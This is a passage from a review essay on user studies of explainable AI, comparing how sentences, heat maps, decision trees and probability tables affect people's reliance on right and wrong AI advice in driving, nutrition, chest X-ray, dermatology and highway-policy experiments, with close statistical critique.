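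Afterwards, people filled in a 30-question survey on how clear and usable the explanations were. The average score, out of 210, was 170 for sentences naming a feature, 167 for relevance scores, 164 for trees and 145 for probability tables. The group without explanations gave 158. Probability tables scored significantly lower than every other kind of explanation, but the differences between sentences, relevance scores and trees were not significant. The statement about experts scored 166, although it contained the same percentage as the top line of the probability table, possibly because people found it easier to imagine where the answer came from.

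Silva and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups in how often people accepted right advice, accepted wrong advice or answered correctly. People who gave higher ratings answered slightly more questions correctly, but the correlation was only 0.15, so ratings accounted for about 2% of the variation in accuracy.

Participants also rated how far they agreed with each suggestion, and the results are in an appendix. For wrong suggestions, the average rating was +10.8 with trees, −13.7 with relevance scores and −13.5 with sentences, where a negative number means disagreement. Both differences from trees were significant, but people with trees did not accept significantly more wrong advice. Silva and colleagues suggest that people may accept a suggestion they disagree with, perhaps because the robot never sounded unsure.

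They also warn against relying on a single rating question. Their test is another reason for caution, because its 1,399 degrees of freedom mean that it treated every response as independent, even though each person gave about five. A rough calculation suggests that a correlation of only 0.1 between one person's responses would make the differences non-significant. The appendix results are a reason to examine trees more closely, but they are weak evidence that trees make people believe wrong advice.

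### Does the null result contradict the driving experiment?

In the driving experiment, the same people over-relied on the AI less when its explanations were sentences than when they were feature maps. The 2022 experiment found no significant difference between groups. Both results can be true, because a non-significant result does not show that the difference is zero.

With 286 people in eight groups, each group had about 36 members. Comparing two groups of that size gives less than a 40% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. Each person saw five wrong suggestions. If everyone had a 40% chance of accepting each one, the difference between two groups would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Differences between people would widen that margin. The fullest display in the used-car experiment raised over-reliance by about 8 points, and this study could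 easily have missed an effect of that size.

The 2022 experiment would contradict the driving result only if it had estimated the difference precisely enough to rule out an effect as large as the one in the car. Even then, the experiments differed in more than their design. Only the drivers knew what a bad reason looked like, and their maps were coloured pictures of a street, whereas the relevance scores were numbers in a table. Both results could be correct if sentences mainly help people spot a sign they already know.

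The null result rules out very large effects. If the format had changed over-reliance by 30 points on these questions, a study with groups of 36 would very probably have detected it.

### When the task changes what people prefer

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested two common shortcuts. One is to ask people to predict what the AI will decide, instead of having them make decisions with its help. The other is to ask which explanations they trust or prefer.

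Participants saw 24 photographs of meals and had to decide whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients on each plate. A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, explained its answers by either showing four photographs of plates it had classed as similar or listing the ingredients it had recognised. When the AI was wrong, the explanation could reveal why. In one case, the four photographs showed that it had misidentified churros with chocolate as sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce.

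In the stand-in task, 183 people read the explanations and predicted the AI's decision. In the other experiment, 102 people judged the meals themselves. Of these, 18 had no AI, 19 saw its suggestions without reasons, and 65 saw its suggestions with both kinds of explanation, one in each half of the session, in counterbalanced order.

| | Predicting the AI: photographs | Predicting the AI: ingredients | Real decisions: photographs | Real decisions: ingredients |
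|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred by | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Trusted more by | 58% | 42% | 35% | 65% |
| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

People who had to predict the AI preferred the photographs, while people who had to make decisions preferred the ingredients. Buçinca and colleagues think effort explains this. Predicting the AI requires studying its explanation, and people found the ingredient lists harder work. Someone who only has to judge a meal can glance at a list, think it looks competent and accept the suggestion.

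The people making real decisions also preferred the ingredient explanations, which protected them less from errors. When the AI was right, they did about equally well with photographs (78%) and ingredients (81%). When it was wrong, they accepted its advice 37% of the time with photographs and 52% with ingredients, since there were only two possible answers and every error meant choosing the AI's. Their ability to tell right advice from wrong (d′) was therefore about 1.10 with photographs and 0.83 with ingredients. Bias also shifted, from −0.22 with photographs to −0.46 with ingredients, so people were more willing to accept advice in the format they preferred.

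A study that measured only total accuracy would have missed this. The AI was right three times out of four, so total accuracy comes to about 74% and 73% for the two formats, which is not a significant difference. People were right 46% of the time without an AI and 68% of the time with unexplained suggestions. Both formats therefore seemed to help, and the choice between them would have rested on people's ratings, which favoured the ingredients.

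The effect on errors is based on only three wrong suggestions per format for each person. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with an almost identical set-up and got the same main results, so the effect is less likely to be a fluke. It is less clear how much of the difference comes from format, because a photograph of a similar plate and a list of ingredients contain different information. A mistaken photograph may also be easier to recognise than a mistaken word.

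The researchers also asked 11 people, mostly graduate students, to think aloud while making the same real decisions. Eight of them preferred the photographs, as in the stand-in task. Thinking aloud may have made them study the explanations more closely. They may also have differed from the online participants in other ways, but asking people to comment on an explanation, a popular research method, may change how they use it.

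### Showing the advice first and the explanation later

If an AI's suggestion and its explanation appear together, an improvement could come from either. The first study in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* showed them one at a time. Twenty-seven master's students solved up to 16 visual puzzles, each with eight possible answers. They first gave an answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Then they saw the AI's answer and could change theirs. Finally, they saw the explanation and could change their answer again.

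| | Before advice | After advice | After explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Average confidence | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The suggestion raised accuracy by almost 13 percentage points but left confidence about the same, while the explanation raised confidence with no measurable effect on accuracy. Anyone who used confidence to judge whether decisions had improved would have credited the explanation with the improvement that came from the suggestion alone.

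The explanation did not help people catch errors either. When the AI was wrong, the share of correct answers was 33.67% both before and after people saw the explanation. When the AI was right, that share fell from 64.81% to 62.04%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

However, with 27 people, the study could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, and the researchers had not calculated its power in advance. The null result is evidence against a large benefit from these explanations, but a small benefit is still possible.

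The study cannot show how much of the rise in confidence came from the explanation. The explanation always came last, so people had also spent more time on the puzzle and had a third chance to consider their answer. That alone could have made them more confident. The study had no comparison group that reached the last step without an explanation, which would have shown how large this effect was.

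The fixed sequence also differs from ordinary use, where people usually see the suggestion and the reason together. The students had already decided what to do with the advice when the explanation appeared, and they may have been unwilling to reconsider. Their first impressions mattered. When their own answer differed from the AI's, they switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time if they had rated their confidence at 1, but 35.9% if they had rated it at 5.

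The study is less suited to comparing formats. Each student received language explanations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one block and heat maps from DCNet, a network trained on this type of puzzle, in the other. Claude solved 10 of the 16 puzzles (62.5%), while DCNet had an accuracy of 87.9% on a standard set. In both blocks, students saw the AI's past accuracy listed as 76%. A difference between the blocks could therefore reflect the quality of the AI as much as the format of its explanations.

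Results also differed by which explanation format students saw first. Early in the session, students who started with language explanations got 43.1% of answers right, compared with 20.0% for those who started with heat maps. The sample was small, so the first group may have been better at the puzzles to begin with.

To limit fatigue, the researchers ended a block of eight puzzles early once a student's first answer had differed from the AI's four times, which gave them enough disagreements to study. Students who often disagreed with the AI therefore completed fewer puzzles.

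### Language models as participants

Large samples of people are expensive, so some researchers have tried using language models instead. They give a model the instructions, the task and the explanation that a participant would have seen, and record its answers. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) did this with 14 models and adapted versions of five earlier studies, then checked whether the models ranked the types of explanation in the same order as people had.

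They focused on order because a model can get the scores wrong and still rank them correctly. They compare this to two badly calibrated thermometers in different rooms, which still show which room is warmer as long as their errors differ by less than the temperatures do. By the same reasoning, models are least dependable when two explanations have nearly the same effect on people, which is also when researchers most need a large sample.

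A rank correlation measures agreement, with 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The average correlation across the models was 0.76 for how likely people said they were to watch a recommended film and 0.67 for how accurately people classified cases with an AI's help. The average over all five studies was 0.65.

The figure of 0.67 is less impressive than it sounds because the human experiment behind it compared only three conditions: no advice, advice with the important features marked, and advice with similar examples. Chen, Liao and colleagues published that experiment in 2023. Three conditions have six possible orders, and three of those give a correlation of at least 0.5 with the human order, so a random guess would do that well half the time. All 14 models had a positive correlation, which is unlikely to be luck, but only four reproduced the human order exactly.

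There were also clear failures. In a study of how explanations help people improve an AI, the orderings from two Claude models had a correlation of −0.5 with the human ordering. In a text-classification task, the models did so well without advice that an explanation had little room to help. Running a model more often does not solve such problems. Kenny and colleagues found that samples of 300 responses recovered about 97% of the pairwise orderings in a model's own full results, which shows that the model's answers are stable but not whether people would agree with them.

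Simulated participants are especially doubtful evidence about over-reliance. If Buçinca and colleagues are right, people accept wrong advice partly because they avoid the effort of checking the reasons. A language model receives the whole explanation as input and doesn't get tired, so its situation may be closer to the stand-in task than to a real decision.

A more basic problem for comparisons of format is that a model given only a description of a feature map cannot show whether people would understand the picture. Kenny and colleagues converted information about which features were important into text with numbers before giving it to the models. A person looking at a feature map has to notice a coloured patch and work out what it means, but a model reading two numbers skips that step. Kenny and colleagues recommend using models to complement tests with people, for instance to choose which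 explanations are worth testing.

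## Do written reasons lead clinicians to accept more wrong advice than heat maps do?

In *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), doctors and medical students rejected wrong advice less often when an AI gave its reasons in writing than when it showed a heat map, by 6.2 percentage points. Written reasons also led them to accept more right advice, so overall they decided correctly about as often with either format. In the driving experiment, people rejected wrong advice more often with written reasons.

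### Eighty X-rays, four displays

The 85 participants ranged from medical students to doctors training as radiologists, and most had studied or worked in the UK or Romania. All could read a chest X-ray, but none was a specialist radiologist. Kayser and colleagues wanted people who knew enough to disagree with an AI but would still consider its advice. They gave each participant a voucher worth $38 for the hour and doubled it for the top 20% of performers.

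Each participant judged 80 X-rays, each shown with some information about the patient and one finding suggested by the AI, such as pneumonia. Participants rated the finding as not present, maybe present or definitely present, and the last two answers counted as agreement with the AI. Because the answers were grouped into only agreement and disagreement, the experiment doesn't measure error recovery.

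Every participant saw 20 X-rays with the advice alone, 20 with a feature map, 20 with a language explanation and 20 with both, in random order with three-minute breaks between sets. To limit carry-over between formats, the researchers told participants that each set came from a different AI, though the same image classifier produced all the advice. The researchers picked cases so that the classifier was right 70% of the time. Each person therefore saw about six wrong suggestions per format, and all the study's findings about wrong advice come from about 24 X-rays.

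Working systems generated both kinds of explanation. A language model trained on sentences from real radiology reports received the image and the classifier's finding, then wrote a reason for that finding. Because of this training, its sentences mention location, size and severity, and use the hedged wording of radiologists. The two formats also differed in content, because the heat maps, which were made with Grad-CAM, marked a region of the lung without describing the supposed finding there.

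### Scoring the explanations

Before the experiment, three radiologists judged whether each suggested finding was present. They also scored the map, the text and the two together from 1 to 7 for how much correct clinical information each contained. The study did not measure faithfulness, which is a separate property.

When the advice was wrong, the radiologists scored the explanation on how well it pointed to signs that would be relevant to the suggested finding, so wrong advice can come with a highly rated explanation. For example, a sentence might accurately describe a shadow that fits the AI's diagnosis even though the patient has something else.

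The three radiologists agreed only moderately about which findings were present, with kappa scores between 0.45 and 0.50 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They disagreed only between "not present" and "maybe present", because the researchers had already discarded cases where one radiologist was sure of a finding and another saw nothing. Still, some of the participants' "mistakes" must have matched the judgement of one of the three radiologists.

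### The statistical model in words

Some X-rays are harder to read than others and some people are better at reading them, so comparing only the average accuracy for each format could mislead. Kayser and colleagues therefore used a regression to estimate the chance of a particular person judging a particular X-ray correctly. It accounts for whether the advice was right, which format the person saw and how correct the radiologists had found the explanation.

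The model includes interactions, so a format can help when the advice is right and hurt when it is wrong, and an explanation's correctness can matter more in one format than in another. It also accounts for each person's skill and each X-ray's difficulty. Difficulty varied much more than skill. Someone with a 70% chance of judging a typical X-ray correctly would have about an 80% chance on one that was one standard deviation easier. A person one standard deviation more skilled would have about a 75% chance on the typical X-ray.

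Adding format and explanation correctness to the model improved its fit to people's answers by more than chance would explain (χ²(12) = 28.21, p = 0.005), so something about the explanations affected people's decisions. The researchers then compared the model's predicted accuracy across conditions, and the accuracy figures below are these adjusted estimates.

### More agreement with right and wrong advice

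People agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when it explained its advice in text, and 63.8% of the time on average with the other explanation types. When the advice was wrong, their accuracy was 6.2 points lower with text than with heat maps, and 7.3 points lower than with text and heat maps together (p < 0.05 for both). Averaged over all cases, the four conditions did not differ significantly.

These figures are consistent if text raised the acceptance of wrong advice by about 7 percentage points and the acceptance of right advice by about 2. Among 100 suggestions, 30 of them wrong, that would mean roughly two extra mistakes and one or two extra correct decisions. Whether the extra correct decisions outweigh the extra mistakes depends on the clinical finding. Treating a patient for a bleed that isn't there and overlooking a real pneumonia cause different harms, but the accuracy score weights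 them equally.

Text seems mainly to have made people more willing to accept advice, though it may also have made them slightly worse at telling right advice from wrong. Suppose that without text they accepted 76% of right suggestions and 35% of wrong ones, which would roughly match the reported level of agreement. The increases just described would then lower their threshold for accepting advice (bias, c) from −0.16 to −0.28 and their ability to tell right from wrong advice (sensitivity, d′) from 1.09 to 0.98. These starting rates are invented, but other plausible rates give similar results.

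Kayser and colleagues conclude that language explanations lead to "severe overreliance". That wording is too strong for a difference of 6 or 7 points, which amounts to less than half an extra wrong suggestion accepted per person across 20 X-rays.

### When the advice and the explanation do not match

The effect of an explanation depended on whether its quality matched that of the advice. Kayser and colleagues split the explanations at the median correctness score, which gives four combinations of explanation quality and advice quality.

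| | Less correct explanation | More correct explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong advice** | *Revealing*: the AI suggests a partly collapsed lung | *Misleading*: the AI suggests bleeding into the air sacs |
| **Right advice** | *Confusing*: the AI recognises aspiration | *Convincing*: the AI recognises pneumonia |

In one case, the AI wrongly suggested atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung. The radiologists had scored its explanations poorly, and seeing these weak explanations helped participants notice the error. They were more accurate than participants who saw only the advice.

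In the misleading case, the AI's suggestion of alveolar haemorrhage (bleeding into the lung's air sacs) was also wrong, but the explanations had high scores and led participants to agree. Across all cases of this kind, participants given a language explanation were 10.1 points more likely to accept the wrong advice than those given no explanation (p < 0.05).

In the confusing case, the AI correctly identified aspiration (food or fluid getting into the lungs), but its explanations were poor, and participants did worse than with the advice alone. In cases like this one, accuracy with text was 6.6 points higher than with heat maps and 5.7 points higher than with both formats together (p < 0.05 for both), because poor text put people off the correct advice less than poor maps did. The same tolerance for weak text would make them miss a warning when the advice was wrong.

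In the convincing case, the AI correctly recognised pneumonia and explained it well. Accuracy was high, especially with text.

The combined format did best in the revealing and convincing cases, where good explanations came with right advice and poor ones with wrong advice. People given text alone decided correctly 76.5% of the time in these cases, by the model's estimate. The reported differences imply about 77% for advice without an explanation, about 79% for maps and about 84% for the combination. The combination was 6.3 points better than no explanation and 7.1 points better than text (p < 0.005 for both), and 4.5 points better than maps (p < 0.05). Elsewhere, Kayser and colleagues report a gain of 4.3 points for the combination in these cases but don't say what they compared it with.

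They suggest that people combine the visual and written clues. A reader with both can check whether the sentence describes what is in the highlighted region, which neither format allows alone. The experiment did not directly test whether people do this. People took 43.1 seconds per X-ray with both formats, hardly any longer than the 42.8 seconds with text alone. They took 39.6 seconds with only a map and 36.0 with just the advice.

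A hospital could not count on this gain, because nobody knows in advance which explanations match the quality of the advice. In the misleading and confusing cases, accuracy fell by 4.9 points with heat maps (p < 0.05) and by 3.9 points with the combination (p = 0.06). Across all cases, the combination was not significantly better than no explanation.

The formats are also harder to compare here than in the study as a whole, because their groups contained partly different X-rays. Each format had its own correctness scores, so an X-ray could count as revealing with its map and as misleading with its text. For the advice-only condition, the researchers sorted the X-rays by their average score in the other three conditions. The statistical model adjusts for difficulty, but it estimates each X-ray's difficulty from a limited number of answers.

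### Which results survive the correction for multiple tests?

Kayser and colleagues compared four conditions across several subsets of cases. With that many comparisons, some will fall below p = 0.05 by chance. They therefore repeated the analysis with the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among significant results. The correction requires smaller p-values when there are more comparisons and when fewer of them have low p-values. If only one of 20 comparisons had a low p-value, for example, that p-value would have to be 0.0025 or less to count as significant.

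The paper reports that some effects lost their significance after the correction. It identifies one that remained significant, the gain from the combined format when the explanation matched the advice, but doesn't report whether the greater acceptance of wrong advice with text did too. The p-values for that effect were reported only as below 0.05 before the correction, so it should count as a tentative finding.

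A rough calculation supports the same view. Eighty-five people each judged six wrong suggestions per format, giving about 510 judgements for each, so the difference between two formats has a standard error of about 3 points. The 6.2-point gap is only about twice that. However, the researchers registered the study before running it and set the sample size using simulations based on four pilot studies, so they had less room to search the data for a result.

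### What the clinicians liked

After the 80 X-rays, participants ranked the four displays, which they still believed to be four different AIs.

| | Average rank | Ranked first | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.85 | 38.9% | 2.2% |
| Text and map | 2.05 | 40.0% | 8.9% |
| No explanation | 2.98 | 14.4% | 47.8% |
| Map | 3.11 | 6.7% | 41.1% |

On average, participants ranked text highest and maps lowest, though slightly more people ranked the combination first and more ranked the unexplained advice last. They also judged the AI with maps to be about 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the two were equally accurate. People who believe a system makes fewer mistakes have less reason to look for them, which may partly explain why participants accepted more wrong advice from the AI with text.

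During the task, participants had also rated how useful each explanation was for deciding whether the AI was right, and text again scored highest. They gave higher ratings when they agreed with the AI, and this difference was larger for text than for maps. High ratings for text may therefore partly reflect how much it persuaded them. When participants correctly rejected the advice, they rated less correct maps as more useful, but there was no such pattern for text. A map that made no sense may have alerted them that the AI was wrong.

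Having to rate every explanation probably made participants study them more closely than they would on a ward, which Kayser and colleagues intended. The experiment is therefore a better test of what people can get from an explanation than of how they would use one when rushed.

Later studies also find that clinicians often, but not always, prefer explanations that include words. In Wagner and Schlippe (2026), *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, 33 physicians gave their highest ratings to a written report combined with a box around the suspicious area. Half of the participants trusted false diagnoses across the formats tested, so the high ratings don't show that a format protects against wrong advice. In Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, 22 general practitioners diagnosed lung diseases with four formats,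 including text with the key passages highlighted. They trusted the highlighted text most and chose it most often as their favourite. The format made no significant difference to accuracy, but accuracy was at least 95% with every format, which left little room for improvement.

The radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026) considered the heat map essential, and one valued it "because I can see what it saw". Some also wanted to know why the AI had reached its conclusion. A radiologist who already knows what a shadow could mean may mostly need to know which shadow the AI reacted to, while a medical student may need the written explanation.

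### Do later clinical studies agree?

Clinical research has rarely tested explanations with wrong advice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies published up to November 2025 in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Most used feature maps or similar methods, and 33 of the 51 (65%) had ten clinicians or fewer. Only six explicitly tested safety, for example by checking whether clinicians followed the AI on cases it got wrong. Of those six, two found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect.

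The review also suggests that feature maps often have little effect. In one of the more rigorous studies it covers, AI advice raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a map raised it to 88.5%, but this further increase was not significant. If maps generally have so little effect, the gap that Kayser and colleagues found may exist more because text persuades people than because maps protect them from wrong advice.

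The closest later comparison is Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, which appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. In two experiments, people diagnosed skin conditions from photographs with an AI's help. Each participant saw the AI's prediction in one of four forms: with only a confidence level, with a Grad-CAM map, with similar images, or with an explanation written by the language model GPT-4V. In one experiment, 623 lay participants distinguished melanomas from harmless moles. In the other, 153 primary care physicians had to name the disease themselves.

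The lay participants showed a pattern similar to that of the clinicians in the X-ray study, but stronger. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy changed with the AI's help.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Feature map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Text | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Text scored 3.9 points higher than heat maps when the AI was right and 5.8 points lower when it was wrong. The AI was right on 10 of every 12 images, so text did better overall. By these figures, text would do worse than heat maps if the AI were right less than about 60% of the time.

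The errors resemble the misleading X-rays. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma. GPT-4V then pointed out that the mole's two halves did not match, a recognised warning sign of melanoma. Xu and colleagues report that the text rarely contained invented signs but often included ones that were only partly present or hard to see.

The physicians did not show this pattern. They benefited most from the prediction without any explanation, and Xu and colleagues describe them as resilient to the AI's errors, even when it gave text explanations. Accounts from the researchers' universities differ on whether this resilience was complete. According to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, wrong advice did not mislead clinicians. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* says the effect of text faded sharply, though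 not completely, with clinical training. Physicians still did worse on cases with wrong advice if they saw the AI's suggestion before making their own diagnosis.

This result may only appear to contradict the X-ray study, because the physicians' task could hardly have revealed the same problem. Without help, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. A doctor who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis has over-relied on the AI, but her accuracy doesn't change. If the physicians started from a similar level on the cases with wrong advice, their accuracy there could not have fallen by more than about 11 points, even if they accepted all of it. The X-ray task had only two possible outcomes, so every wrong suggestion that a participant accepted counted as a mistake. The physician experiment is good evidence that text did no great damage to diagnoses on a hard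 task, but weaker evidence that physicians recognized the wrong advice.

Two studies from August 2026 used no feature maps but support the finding that a good reason for wrong advice is dangerous. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports on one by Song and colleagues, in which ten readers evaluated 100 chest cases with suggestions and written reasons from OpenAI's GPT-5 or GPT-4o. With better reasons, the odds of rejecting a right suggestion were 0.79 times as high, and the odds of accepting a wrong one were 1.71 times as high. In one case, the model mistook a solitary fibrous tumour, which is rare and sounds benign, for a synovial sarcoma and gave a convincing argument for that diagnosis. Four of five readers accepted it. More expert readers accepted wrong suggestions less often, which fits the difference between lay people and physicians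 in the skin study.

In the other, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, then saw an AI's answer with the sources it cited. They judged whether each source supported the AI's answer and could change their own. When the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they judged that no source supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if they judged that at least one did. These numbers are small, and some physicians may have judged a source as supportive because the AI's answer had already persuaded them.

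Longer explanations do not always increase over-reliance, however. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 radiologists in the United States each diagnosed 20 cases. Some worked without AI, and the rest received advice from GPT-4 in one of three written formats. With a short answer of about 60 words, radiologists followed wrong diagnoses 25% to 31% of the time, depending on whether the explanation was correct. The rate was 30% with step-by-step reasoning of about 190 words, and 63% to 80% with a list of five possible diagnoses, each briefly justified. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that such a list makes people feel it already covers every possibility.

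Radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning were also the most accurate, scoring 7.2 points higher than those shown the short answer. But the groups did not get the same advice, because GPT-4 itself was right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, against 75% for the short answer and 65% for the first diagnosis when it gave a list). In the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant.

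## Why can people dislike a decision tree and still learn more from it?

The experiments so far compared formats that also differed in content. In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) tried to keep the content the same by showing people one set of driving rules as a decision tree, text or program code. They then asked people to predict what a simulated car would do. People predicted better with the tree than with text, but rated a simplified text as more useful. Nobody received advice to accept or reject, so the experiment measured how well people understood the AI.

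### One set of rules in four forms

The car drove on a three-lane highway and followed a fixed *policy*, a rule that determines its action in every situation. The policy was a decision tree, so the tree people saw showed how the car actually decided. It had seven checks and eight end points, and each decision took three checks.

Each participant saw the whole policy in one of four forms:

- the tree;
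- plain text, which a template produced from the tree;
- simplified text, with easier wording and indented lines;
- or a program, written as if-else statements.

Tambwekar and Gombolay consider all four equally complete, but the source of the plain text is uncertain. In an earlier account of the experiment, *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*, Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2022) describe it differently, as coming from a collection in which online workers built driving policies as trees and then described them in their own words. A person's description might be less exact than a template's.

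The earlier account, dated 3 February 2022, already includes all 231 participants, so the sessions took place before then. The participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, first watched a one-minute video of the car, which ended either at a finish line or in a crash. They then watched four eight-second clips. After each, they chose the car's next actions from five options, such as "move right and speed up", and rated their confidence. Next, they answered the same four questions with the explanation. Finally, they rated the explained car in a survey. Sessions took 18 minutes on average.

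### Scoring the predictions

In this kind of test, which researchers call *forward simulation*, people see the AI's input and predict its output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, distinguish it from *counterfactual simulation*, in which people see what the AI did in one case and predict what it would do if the case were changed. They also measured how well people predicted before seeing any explanation, because some of an AI's behaviour is easy to guess without one.

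Tambwekar and Gombolay's score combines the before-and-after comparison with confidence:

score = Σ (c × δ) after the explanation − Σ (c × δ) before it

Here δ is +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for an incorrect one, and c is confidence, from 0.2 ("not confident") to 1 ("extremely confident"). Each sum covers the four questions. For example:

| Question | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
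| 1 | Right, 0.4 | Right, 0.8 | +0.4 |
| 2 | Wrong, 0.6 | Right, 0.6 | +1.2 |
| 3 | Wrong, 0.2 | Wrong, 0.4 | −0.2 |
| 4 | Right, 0.4 | Right, 0.8 | +0.4 |
| **Sum** | **0** | **1.8** | **+1.8** |

This person's score is 1.8. Only 1.2 of that comes from the one answer they corrected. The other 0.6 comes from changes in confidence about answers that stayed right or stayed wrong. An explanation that only made people more confident in answers they already had right would therefore also raise the score.

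The formula also rewards claiming high confidence. Someone who is right 60% of the time would average 0.2 points per question by always claiming extreme confidence, but only 0.12 by always choosing the middle of the scale. Tambwekar and Gombolay also report the number of correct answers, which is easier to interpret.

All four groups saw an explanation on their second attempt, so some of the improvement could come from watching the clips again. This does not bias the comparison between formats, because every group had a second attempt.

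### Better predictions, lower ratings

| Measure | Significant differences |
|---|---|
| Correct answers with the explanation | Tree above plain text (p < 0.01) and simplified text (p < 0.001) |
| Score | Tree (p < 0.001) and program (p < 0.05) above simplified text |
| Perceived usefulness | Simplified text above tree (p < 0.05) and program (p < 0.001) |
| Ease of use | Tree and both texts above program (p < 0.001) |
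| Intention to use | Simplified text above program (p < 0.05) |
| Trust | None |

The usefulness questions included whether the explained car would improve the participant's performance. People rated the tree lower on this than the simplified text, even though they predicted more accurately with the tree. They got no feedback on their answers, so they probably had to judge by how the task felt. Each person also saw only one format, so those who saw the tree could not know how much harder the questions would have been with a paragraph.

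"Dislike" overstates how poorly participants rated the decision tree. They rated it less useful than simplified text, but Tambwekar and Gombolay report no significant disadvantage in ease of use, intention to use or trust. The program was the unpopular format. One participant called it "functionally useless", and another said it made them second-guess their first choice.

Both videos showed the same policy, but watching the car crash made people's attitude to it worse. The crash had no significant effect on their ratings of usefulness or ease of use, or on their scores for how well they learned the car's rules. One test suggested that the crash affected trust, but this is uncertain because the data did not meet the test's assumptions.

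Education was related to ratings of usefulness, ease of use and attitude, though the paper doesn't include the direction of the relationship. It was not a significant factor in any prediction measure. Whether people described themselves as visual or verbal learners made no significant difference to ratings or predictions.

### Did the tree help people without computing experience?

Computing experience may have mattered more than the average result suggests. Only 46 of the 231 participants reported having any. According to the 2022 account, people with little experience scored better with simplified text than with the tree. The 2024 paper more cautiously reports that their "relative" scores improved with simplified text.

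Both statements are based on the figure −2.16. It is probably an interaction, meaning the amount by which the tree's lead over simplified text shrinks among people with little computing experience. The reported lead is 2.52 points on a scale from −8 to 8. If that is the lead among people with computing experience, the lead among everyone else was only about 0.36.

The standard errors also suggest that the reported differences are not simple averages over all participants. The tree's lead over simplified text is 1.26 correct answers out of four, with a standard error of 0.37. With about 58 people per format, a simple comparison of averages would have a standard error that large only if about half of each group got every question right and the other half got every one wrong. A regression that estimates the lead for one level of experience could easily have a standard error of that size.

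This is an inference, because the paper doesn't report how the regression coded experience. If it is correct, the tree's large advantage depends on about a dozen experienced people per format. The experiment would then be good evidence that trees help people used to flow charts or code, but weak evidence that they help everyone else.

The more experience people had, the smaller the advantage of both texts over the program in ratings of usefulness, ease of use and attitude.

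### Why a tree might help

A decision tree shows when the AI would act differently. Suppose a self-driving car moves right when another car is close ahead, the left lane is blocked and the right lane is free. A reader who wonders what would happen if the right lane were blocked too can see on the neighbouring branch that the car would slow down. In a paragraph, that information may be several sentences away, and the reader has to find the sentence where only the third condition differs.

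A tree also lets people skip checks that do not apply. To predict one move, they go through three checks and ignore the other four. A text that spelled out all eight routes would contain 24 conditions, many of them repeated.

The order of a tree's checks is also informative. *CORTEX* (2025), which presents a method for extracting rules and trees from other models, notes that a tree's hierarchy indicates which features are important, while a list of written rules does not. One participant in the highway experiment said the tree helped them focus on the other car "that was the biggest factor" in the AI's decisions. Tambwekar and colleagues point out that the participant was right, because the policy depended most on the closest car.

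The program's result fits this explanation, since code also keeps the branches visible and people scored higher with it than with simplified text. But the simplified text was also indented, and the experiment did not vary these features one at a time. The visible branches may also help explain why people in Silva and colleagues' city-driving experiment made fewer consecutive mistakes with trees.

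### What a tree costs

Reading a tree takes effort. In the city-driving experiment, people took longer with trees than with sentences or maps. The highway study doesn't report reading times for each format, so its tree readers may have predicted better partly because they spent longer on the questions.

People also have to learn how to use a tree. In *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, a preprint of the same study, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023) mention a participant who struggled with the tree and wanted animated instructions. They expect most users would rather have the explanation adapted to them than learn a useful format.

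The bigger drawback is size. A complete tree d checks deep has 2^d − 1 checks, or 7 at a depth of three, 63 at six and 1,023 at ten. Following one case through the largest tree still takes only ten steps. But the tree's main advantage is that it lets people see what would change the decision, and that becomes much harder when the relevant branches no longer fit on a page.

Some simple rules need a large decision tree. "Approve the loan if income is higher than debt" is one short sentence, but an ordinary tree compares one number at a time with a fixed value. It has to approximate the rule with many small steps, such as whether income is above 20,000, whether debt is below 20,000, and whether income is above 25,000. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) gives a similar example and argues that the resulting rules are no more informative to a person than a neural network's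 weights.

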